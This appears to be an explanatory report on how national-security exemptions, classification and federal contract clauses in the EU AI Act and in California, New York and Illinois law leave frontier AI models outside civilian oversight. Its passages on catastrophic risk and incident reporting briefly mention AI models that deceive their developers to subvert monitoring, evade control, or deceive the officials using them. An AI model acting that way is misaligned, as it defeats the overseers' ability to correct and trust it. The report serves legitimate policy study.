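# National-security exemptions and classified work as gaps in the oversight of AI developers

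## What does it mean for an AI model to be outside civilian oversight?

A national-security exemption is a legal provision that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity from a law or from one of its duties. Recent AI laws contain such exemptions, and the companies those laws regulate also work for armed forces and intelligence services. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology firms to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A civilian law can therefore apply to some deployments of a model but not others.

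A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a more precise definition, and several have based theirs on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, reprinted in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Under the bill, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, count as "large" and have heavier duties.

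A civilian overseer is a body outside the military and intelligence services that is allowed to demand information from an AI developer. Examples include the EU's AI Office, state agencies and independent auditors.

### What civilian overseers ask for

The most basic demand is notice that a model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's summary in *Article 52*. The two weeks can therefore start before training ends. The Commission may also designate a model that no company has reported, but only once it "becomes aware" of the model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate the risks, and the Commission has had powers to enforce these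 duties since 2 August 2026.

California relies more on publication. When a frontier developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

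This law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a model that never leaves the company triggers no transparency report. For such models, large developers need only send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

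Access for evaluators, which lets outsiders test the model itself instead of relying on the company's account of it, is the weakest of these demands. California requires large developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment but gives evaluators no right to test the models. Civilian overseers therefore get nearly all their information from the developer, and if the developer has a lawful reason to withhold it, they may have no information to work from.

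### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Most of the examples here are from the United States, because most of the developers concerned are American and because the country's rules are public. President Obama set out those rules in Executive Order 13526, which is reproduced in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009).

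An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
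4. The official can identify or describe damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage sets the level. "Confidential" stands for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

The second condition means that a developer cannot make its commercial model a state secret by marking it classified. A contractor that believes it has produced something worth classifying must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Work under a government contract does meet the condition, because the contractor produces it for the government. One of the eight categories covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security, which could include much of what an overseer would want to ask about a military AI model.

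To see classified information, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The order defines a need to know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. A clearance alone therefore does not give access, and a state regulator with cleared staff still depends on the federal executive to agree that they need the information. A cleared overseer is a person or body outside a programme that has obtained this authorisation in order to check the programme.

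Special access programmes restrict access to classified information more tightly than its classification level alone would. Only a handful of senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal access rules will not protect it. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) described three grades of these programmes in the Defense Department. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, while the existence of an unacknowledged programme is classified. A waived programme is exempt from the normal notification to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defence committees may be told about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that intelligence agencies have an equivalent, called controlled access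 programmes, and that some of these are known only to the people with access to them.

The classification rules limit secrecy. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Agencies must review each special access programme every year. The US Code, as published on GovInfo, also requires certain nondisclosure agreements to allow disclosures to Congress. But only "authorized holders" of the information, people who already have access, can use the executive order's procedure for challenging a classification. An outsider who asks for records may be told that the agency will neither confirm nor deny that they exist.

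### Three ways to drop from view

A scope exclusion is an exemption under which the law does not apply at all. Article 2(3) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes AI systems where, and in so far as, someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". For these systems, the Act does not require a company to give notice, carry out a risk assessment or tell anyone that it is relying on the exclusion, so a regulator cannot distinguish a company that is lawfully silent from one that has nothing to declare.

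Under a redaction right, the law still requires the document, but the developer may withhold parts of it. California lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. They have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader then at least knows that something is missing. But the description can also be limited, because the developer owes it only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If the existence of a programme is classified, the developer might be able to say very little.

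California's law also has a narrower exemption in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this exclusion. The developer is still subject to the law, but a risk assessment that follows the definition can omit what a federal agency lawfully does with the model. The exemption covers only lawful activity, but someone has to judge whether the activity was lawful, and the people best placed to do so may be the ones carrying it out.

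In other cases another part of government does the checking in secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the provision mentions no state or foreign regulator. The people assessing these models may well understand cyber operations better than any civilian office does, but the civilian overseer may never learn what they found.

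One model can fall under all three arrangements. A version for a defence ministry might lie outside the AI Act, appear as a gap in a Californian document, and have a classified test result in Washington. Such a model would have been examined, though perhaps not in full by any single examiner.

### Exempt uses, exempt models and exempt developers

Suppose a developer sells a model to the public and also lets an intelligence agency run an identical copy on a classified network. As Article 2(3) is worded, the agency's use is exempt from the AI Act, while the developer keeps its duties for what it sells to civilians. The regulator knows the model and may have read its risk assessment, but it does not know what the agency does with its copy.

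A government variant is harder to classify if the developer has trained the copy further on intelligence reports or relaxed the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. The old risk assessment arguably still applies if the variant is only the old model with a new customer, but a new model made for defence alone may be exempt and have abilities that no public document covers. California requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But a large developer's own published framework describes how it determines when a modification is substantial enough, so the company has a large say in whether a variant counts as a new model.

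An exempt developer would be a company or agency that had no obligations under an AI law for any of its models. Neither the AI Act's exclusion nor California's grants that status to a company merely because it has military customers. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private firm can benefit from it, but a defence contractor that sells a chatbot to schools cannot rely on it for the chatbot. The closest equivalent to an exempt developer under the AI Act would be an organisation that built AI only for defence and national security, because each of its products would be exempt.

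These categories depend on a system's purpose, which is difficult to determine. The same system may help an intelligence service track foreign spies and help police watch a demonstration, and according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. An exemption for a use can also come to cover an entire model without any change in the law, if the developer stops selling the model to civilians and keeps the government as its only customer.

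### Why an unseen model matters

Releasing a model is a form of oversight, because customers, rivals and academic researchers all try it and find abilities and faults that the company missed or did not report. A model that stays on a closed network is not tested in this way. A small group inside a company or an agency could then have capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that nobody else knows about or has prepared for. Some researchers argue that such a group could use these capabilities to seize power.

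There is reason for concern even without a conspiracy. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers it had in mind, and none of these depends on who the customer is. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a government variant did this, every other developer of similar models would have reason to want to know, but secrecy could confine the knowledge to the people who happened to discover it.

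### Why the exemptions exist

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the broad purpose of classification policy as making it less likely that people or foreign nations will gain access to government-held information and use it to do harm. AI models raise the usual concerns and some new ones. If an agency trains a model on its intercepts, the model's answers may reveal whom the agency has been listening to. A published evaluation of a military cyber model would show an adversary which weaknesses the model finds and which it misses. These risks are a strong argument for withholding test results and training data, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that a model exists, unless that fact would itself reveal an operation.

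The European exclusion also rests on the limits of the Union's powers. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. *Recital 24* of the AI Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, cites that article for the military exclusion and adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. On this view, the Union lacked the power to supervise its members' armed forces. California's carve-out for federal activity may reflect a similar limit on what a state can regulate, although the enacted text gives no reason for it. Such limits explain why oversight should fall to other bodies, chiefly national governments, but not whether those bodies exercise it.

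Wider access could also lead to more leaks. A foreign service can bribe, deceive or hack each additional reader, which is why the American order keeps the membership of special access programmes "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programmes, it allows an agency head to limit the oversight office's access to that office's director. Theft of the models themselves is also a concern. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 memorandum directed US agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

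Civilian lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law, and requires its Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. It is unclear whether the office could keep a determined intelligence service out of its files. The danger depends on what the office holds. A rival would gain much less from stealing a list of model names than from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because with the weights it would have the model itself.

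## What does the EU AI Act's national-security exemption cover?

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts military, defence and national-security work. Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, describes how the legislators meant the exemption to work. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but recitals cannot override them. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of simplifications, amended the Act. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2, but Article 2(3) keeps its 2024 wording in the amended text reproduced by Holistic AI, a firm that sells compliance assessments.

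### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' competences in national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

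The Act also excludes AI systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the Union, if their output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Without this clause, the Act could cover an American contractor that used AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European defence ministry, because Article 2(1) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union.

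The words "where and in so far" limit the exemption to a particular activity, so a company cannot carry it over from one contract to the next.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption, since a single civilian purpose brings a system under the Act. But Article 2(3) gives no test for establishing a system's purposes and doesn't require a ministry to confirm them. Elsewhere, the Act's official text from the Council of the EU defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If regulators apply the same definition here, most of the evidence of exclusivity will come from the company that benefits from the exemption.

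The exclusion applies to systems "with or without modification", so it covers both off-the-shelf products and government variants. Relaxing a system's safeguards does not affect whether an agency qualifies for the exclusion. The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors on the same terms as armies.

The AI Act's national-security exemption does not depend on whether a system is classified. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, does exclude products "specifically designed to process classified information", according to the copy on Springlex (2024). It also does not require anyone to supply information if disclosure would be contrary to a member state's essential security interests. Article 2 of the AI Act has neither provision. A developer therefore cannot exempt a system by showing that it is classified,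 and has to show what the system is for.

### Later civilian use and mixed purposes

Recital 24 works through the cases in which a system crosses the line between security and civilian use.

| Situation | Status under recital 24 |
|---|---|
| A system serves only military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |
| Someone later uses that system for policing, humanitarian work or another civilian purpose, even temporarily | Inside the Act; the organisation using it must ensure that it complies |
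| A provider sells one system for both excluded and civilian purposes | Inside the Act; the provider must ensure that it complies, but security agencies may still use it for excluded purposes |
| An army or intelligence service adopts a system sold for civilian purposes | That use is outside the Act |

When an exempt system moves into civilian use, the user must make sure it complies with the Act. A police force that borrowed an intelligence service's software would have this duty even though it did not build the software and might lack the documents to check it. The recital does not require anyone to tell a regulator about the change, although the Act's ordinary duties may require it once the system is in scope.

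Duties under the Act depend heavily on whether a use counts as policing or as national security. Police who want to run live facial recognition in public places must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they may start without authorisation and request it within 24 hours. They must also notify two civilian regulators of each use. An intelligence service that ran the same software on the same cameras, exclusively for national security, would have none of these duties under the Act.

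The police notifications must leave out "sensitive operational data", meaning data that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if it became public. A civilian overseer can therefore already learn under the Act that an agency is using a sensitive tool without learning the details of the investigation. The legislators chose not to apply a similar procedure to national security.

### How the exclusion grew

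The exemption in the European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, covered only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law [ECNL], 2022). Slovenia later extended it to national security in a compromise text, while holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) traces the exemption's wording to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. In 2021, member states tried to add an exclusion to that regulation covering both public and private actors. Vogiatzoglou describes this as a response to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that had limited their freedom to invoke national security. The AI Act then adopted the provision almost word for word.

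It is harder to say which governments pushed hardest for the exclusion. The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022 and concluded negotiations with the European Parliament a year later. In January 2024 the Council's presidency sent the governments an analysis of the final compromise. That analysis, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), says the text "makes it clear that national security is excluded". The negotiators had adjusted Article 2(3) to match other recent laws, and the recital kept the wording of the Council's mandate. The analysis names no government as the exclusion's sponsor. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) also concludes that the final Act followed the Council's position, but adds that the Act may still affect defence.

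The recital bases the exclusion for both military and intelligence work on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It describes public international law as the better framework for military and defence work, but for intelligence work it refers to "specific national rules". How much oversight an intelligence service's AI receives therefore depends largely on the country.

### Does the exemption reach general-purpose models?

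The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system combines one or more models with an interface and other components that let people use it. Frontier developers' most important duties, including notification and risk assessment, apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks.

The exclusions in Article 2(3) mention only "AI systems". Article 2(6), which exempts scientific research, and Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release, both refer to "AI systems or AI models". Recitals 24 and 25 follow the same pattern. The difference in wording supports two readings.

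On a narrow reading, the exemption does not cover models. A developer that sold a powerful general-purpose model to a European defence ministry would still have to notify the Commission about it, even though the system built around the model was exempt. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In the Slovenian compromise text that ECNL quoted, the research exemption also referred only to systems. The legislators later added models to that exemption but not to the one for national security. When they reopened Article 2 in the 2026 Omnibus, they again left the national-security wording unchanged, although the Omnibus had other aims. According to Vogiatzoglou, the Court of Justice also interprets security derogations from EU law strictly.

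On a broad reading, the security exclusion omits models by accident. The 2021 draft dealt mainly with systems, and legislators added the rules for models after generative AI had spread, according to a law firm's briefing, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025). The drafters may never have updated the exclusion. The opening words of Article 2(3) provide a better argument for this reading, because they apply to the whole Regulation and protect the member states' competences "in any event". If a ministry commissions a model from a private company, requiring the company to report the model to Brussels arguably interferes with national security. Exempting a system would also protect few secrets if the developer had to document the capabilities of the model inside it.

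The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that the developer also sells commercially, because the commercial sales create the duties whatever the ministry does. The broad reading is more plausible for a model built solely for one member state's armed forces, but only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

Neither reading does much to exempt an American developer's work for the Pentagon, because the opening words of Article 2(3) protect only the competences of EU member states. But the developer may not need an exemption. The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market "in the Union", and a model delivered only to an American agency on an American network is not placed on that market. For a secret American model, this territorial limit is probably a bigger gap in oversight than Article 2(3).

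A specialised model may also fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because it is not general enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a protein-design model that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper finds that ESM3 does not seem to qualify as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the current rules, and attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but interpret the Act narrowly. A defence model trained for one scientific or military task could be excluded for the same reason.

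### Notification and models used only internally

The notification duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. A model can qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the presidency's note, this figure was a compromise between the Council, which had wanted 10^26, and the Parliament, which had wanted something below 10^25. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes. It can also designate individual models based on factors such as their number of parameters, training data and number of business users.

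The two-week period for giving notice can begin before training ends, but under recital 97 the duties of model providers apply once the model is on the market. If a company plans to sell a model, the two rules can be reconciled, because the company gives notice early and takes on the full set of duties at release. How the rules apply to a model that the company never intends to release is less clear.

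*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines this problem and calls it an open question. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, or may never release it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

The argument that the Act does not cover general-purpose models used only inside a company rests on the Act's text. The Act applies to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, which includes the provider's own use in the Union. It applies to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely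 internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo's best reply relies on another sentence in recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to build a model into a system to give it the tools, permissions and data access it needs to do much useful work. On this argument, a company that gives its European staff an unreleased coding assistant has placed the underlying model on the market. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

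The research exemption could still remove many internal models from the Act, although it covers only those "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Pistillo argues that improving a commercial product does not count. He draws on EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. By that distinction, a small model trained to study deception would qualify for the exemption, while a frontier model that helped to train its commercial successor would not. This interpretation is plausible, but chemicals law limits scientific research to one tonne a year, and there is no equivalent figure for AI.

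The argument from recital 97 is weaker if the system is exempt. Suppose a developer builds a model into a system for a European intelligence service and uses the model for nothing else. Under the recital, the model counts as being on the market because the system is in service, but the Act does not apply to that system. The developer could reasonably argue that an exempt system cannot trigger a duty for the model inside it. However, selling the model to the service may itself be a commercial supply in the Union, which would place the model on the market regardless of the recital.

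### What the AI Office may demand

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers must supply technical documentation on request. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also assess and mitigate that risk, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

The Commission's powers over providers go well beyond California's. Under Articles 91 to 93, it may demand any further information it needs to check a provider's compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model through a programming interface or the source code, and may appoint independent experts to do so. It may then ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines, including those for refusing a request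 for information, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can use these powers only on models that the Act covers. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to possible risks, but only if the panel knows that the model exists. The *Digital Omnibus* confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It also extends the AI Office's exclusive authority over systems built on such models to cases where different companies in the same corporate group developed the model and the system. National authorities still supervise most other organisations that use these systems, but neither they nor the AI Office has authority under the Act over an exempt deployment.

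The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, could reveal some government variants. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes how people have used the model and are expected to use it. As Pistillo notes, the report must also describe the versions that the developer sells or uses, including differences in their risks and safeguards. A developer that had made a version with weaker safeguards for a defence ministry might therefore have to report it. Whether the developer could leave that version out depends on whether Article 2(3) applies to models. If it does not, the developer has no obvious ground in Article 2 for withholding the information, but the secrecy laws of the customer's country may forbid disclosure.

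### What the Court of Justice has ruled

In October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two surveillance cases that bear on the exemption. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that required telecoms companies to pass communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain such data. The Court held that EU law applied in both cases because the national laws imposed duties on private companies whose handling of data EU law already regulated. It rejected the governments' argument that the laws fell outside EU law because they concerned national security.

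Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to what governments do themselves, without involving private actors. The AI Act's exclusion makes no such distinction, since it applies "regardless of the type of entity". She argues that the exclusion arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which she treats as part of EU primary law and so superior to the Act.

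The rulings may not extend that far. They concerned data-protection legislation that already applied to the companies, and held that a government could not avoid it by citing national security. In the AI Act, the legislators themselves chose to exclude private suppliers. Article 4(2) may not require an exclusion this wide, but that does not mean the Union had to regulate everything it could. A court could interpret the exclusion narrowly without striking it down.

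The rulings are more useful for defining national security. The Court described it as the interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. A threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, which distinguishes it from the general and permanent risk of crime or disorder. A government that labelled routine border checks as national security would struggle to meet this test. But the test concerns threats at a particular time, and Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply it when putting a product on the market.

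If a security agency's AI system uses personal data that a private company or a police force collected, EU data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights may apply even though the AI Act does not. These laws protect the people whose data is used, but they do not provide the AI Office with a risk assessment or information about whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

### The critics and the reply from national competence

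ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology have criticised the exemption. Critics fear that governments will invoke it for systems that interfere with human rights in situations that have little to do with national security, such as border management. The member states have no common definition of national security, which makes this easier. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for invoking national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* also warns that Europe's defence sector is already developing and using AI outside the Act's risk rules, and that it is unclear who decides where military use ends.

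Governments reply that the treaties leave national security to them. National parliaments, courts and oversight bodies can supervise the security services, and a Union regulator that demanded documents from a service's suppliers might learn what the service was doing. This is a serious argument for keeping the Commission out of military operations. It is a weaker argument for exempting companies, because the Union regularly sets safety rules for products sold across its internal market, and a duty to test a model need not affect how an army uses it. Article 2(3) also does not make the exemption conditional on any checks by national bodies.

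Commercial incentives may limit the damage, because building a separate AI system solely for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable, as Vogiatzoglou suggested in 2024. This argument probably still holds for a small supplier with one product and a few police customers. It is less reassuring about the large firms that have agreed to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

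### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also says that states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the states' democratic institutions.

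The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition. The AI convention's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security from its scope. Vogiatzoglou therefore finds the AI convention's exemption particularly hard to justify, but adds that all EU members remain liable under human-rights law if their use of AI violates it. A person harmed by a secret system could in principle bring a claim against the state, but would first have to find out that the state had used it.

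## What do US laws and rules leave out?

Frontier developers' legal duties in the United States come mainly from state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the EU's AI Act, none of these laws excludes military or intelligence work as a whole, but each makes concessions to the federal government. Federal agencies follow separate rules on their own use of AI, and those rules treat national security systems differently.

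### California's exclusion for federal activity

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the law's main duties rely on that definition, so the exclusion also applies to its rules on developers' published safety frameworks, risk assessments, false statements and the protection of employees who report dangers. If an agency lawfully used a model for cyberattacks, the developer could omit the danger of those attacks from both its public and its confidential reports.

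The exclusion does not cover every risk from a model the federal government uses. If foreign spies stole a government variant and attacked a power grid with it, the risk would come from the thieves. A developer's own errors in training the variant are also hard to describe as government activity. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when an agency lawfully runs a model and loses control of it, because the harm then comes from both a lawful operation and a malfunction. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a narrow reading of the exclusion.

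Some incident reports do not depend on the definition. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury. On its face, this duty applies even if the model was running on an agency's network, although the developer would first have to find out about the incident. The rule on deceptive models is narrower. It covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, so it would not cover a model that deceived the intelligence officers using it.

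### When delivery to an agency counts as deployment

California's SB 53 requires a developer to issue a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party. The law does not define "third party", but the term's ordinary meaning includes a federal agency. A developer that trained a new model solely for the Pentagon would therefore have to issue a report by the time it delivered the model.

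The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include risk summaries. For a secret model, even the release date and intended uses could be sensitive.

An agency can have a model without any new report in several situations. The developer does not have to report an identical copy of a model it has already reported, because the copy is neither new nor modified. Giving an agency a model primarily for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the government's classified testing of unreleased models does not trigger a report either. If the agency trains its copy further on its own data, the developer does not have to report the resulting variant, because the agency made it and the developer has not deployed it. The developer may not know what the variant can do.

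### What a developer may redact

The right to redact for national security covers the safety framework and transparency reports that a developer publishes. The redactions must be "necessary", and the developer decides what is necessary without asking a regulator. The state's attorney general can sue over a report that does not comply, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would need a reason to suspect a violation, and the main clue would be the developer's own description of what it removed.

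SB 53 does not expressly authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand the unredacted information that developers must keep for five years. The attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, but the federal government could object to releasing any classified passages. The retained copy is probably more useful for checking redactions that protect trade secrets than those that protect classified information.

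A right to redact applies only to documents that the developer publishes. Even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model existed, so a developer that wanted to conceal a model's existence would need some other legal ground for publishing nothing.

### The clause on federal contracts

Under section 5(d) of SB 53, if the act "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails to the extent of the conflict. The clause does not mention national security or classification, so a contract with the Department of Agriculture could qualify just as one with the National Security Agency could.

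The clause applies only where a contract "strictly conflicts" with the act, so a contract with no terms on disclosure would leave the developer's duties intact. If a contract prohibited disclosure of a model's test results, the conflict would cover only those results, and the developer could still publish a report with them redacted. But if the contract prohibited the developer from revealing that the model existed, no public report could satisfy both the contract and the act, and the duty to publish would probably not apply.

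The clause also refers to a contract "between" the agency and the developer. Developers can reach government customers through another company, such as a cloud provider, and may then have no contract with the agency. As worded, the clause would not cover a secrecy term that the developer agreed to only with that company, although federal secrecy law might still apply.

Contract terms can limit a developer's safety measures as well as its disclosures. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. Suppose a developer committed in its framework to restrict any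 model found to have a dangerous capability, but an agency with such a contract refused to approve the restriction. The contract would then strictly conflict with SB 53's requirement, so the requirement would not apply to that agency's copy of the model.

Without a clause like this, a developer could face a state penalty for keeping a promise to the federal government, and some developers might refuse government work as a result. But the developer and the agency write the contract themselves, so they can decide how much of the act applies. SB 53 does not require either of them to tell California that they have done so.

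### What California is still owed

A developer with classified contracts still has most of its duties under SB 53. It must publish a safety framework that applies to its frontier models and describes how it secures the weights of unreleased ones. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban does not require the developer to mention a secret model, but falsely claiming in public to have no unreleased models with dangerous capabilities could break the law.

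Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and these are probably the most valuable remaining source of information. Developers generally run a model in-house to train and test it before they deliver it, so the state could learn about the risks of a future government model at that stage. The exclusion for federal activity should not apply then, because the company itself is using the model. The redaction right does not apply either, because the developer does not publish the summaries.

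SB 53 requires only a "summary of any assessment" and doesn't specify its contents. A developer might describe the risks of its internal models in general terms without naming the models. It could not lawfully send classified details to state employees who are not authorised to see them, so it would have to write an unclassified version. Once an agency starts using a model on its own network, that use is no longer internal to the developer, and the summaries don't have to cover it.

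California may also stop receiving some incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting scheme that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if the scheme sends no reports to California. Developers that opt into the scheme and follow it count as complying with the state's incident rules. If California accepted a confidential federal channel as equivalent, developers might no longer report AI incidents to the state. They would still have to send the summaries of internal risk, which a different section requires.

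### New York and Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The differences that matter for federal work are mostly in the other provisions.

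| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National-security redactions in published documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, including in the audit report |
| Gives way to conflicting federal contract terms | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
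| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The contract clause is the most important difference. A developer that withholds a report from New York or Illinois because of a federal contract cannot rely on the state's own statute. It must show that federal law overrides the state's requirement, which is harder to argue if the information is confidential under the contract but not classified.

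New York also has a stronger rule on federal incident reporting. A developer that reports to a federal scheme instead of to the state must send copies to the state at the same time. Illinois doesn't require copies, but it accepts a federal scheme only if the scheme also requires independent audits equivalent to those Illinois requires.

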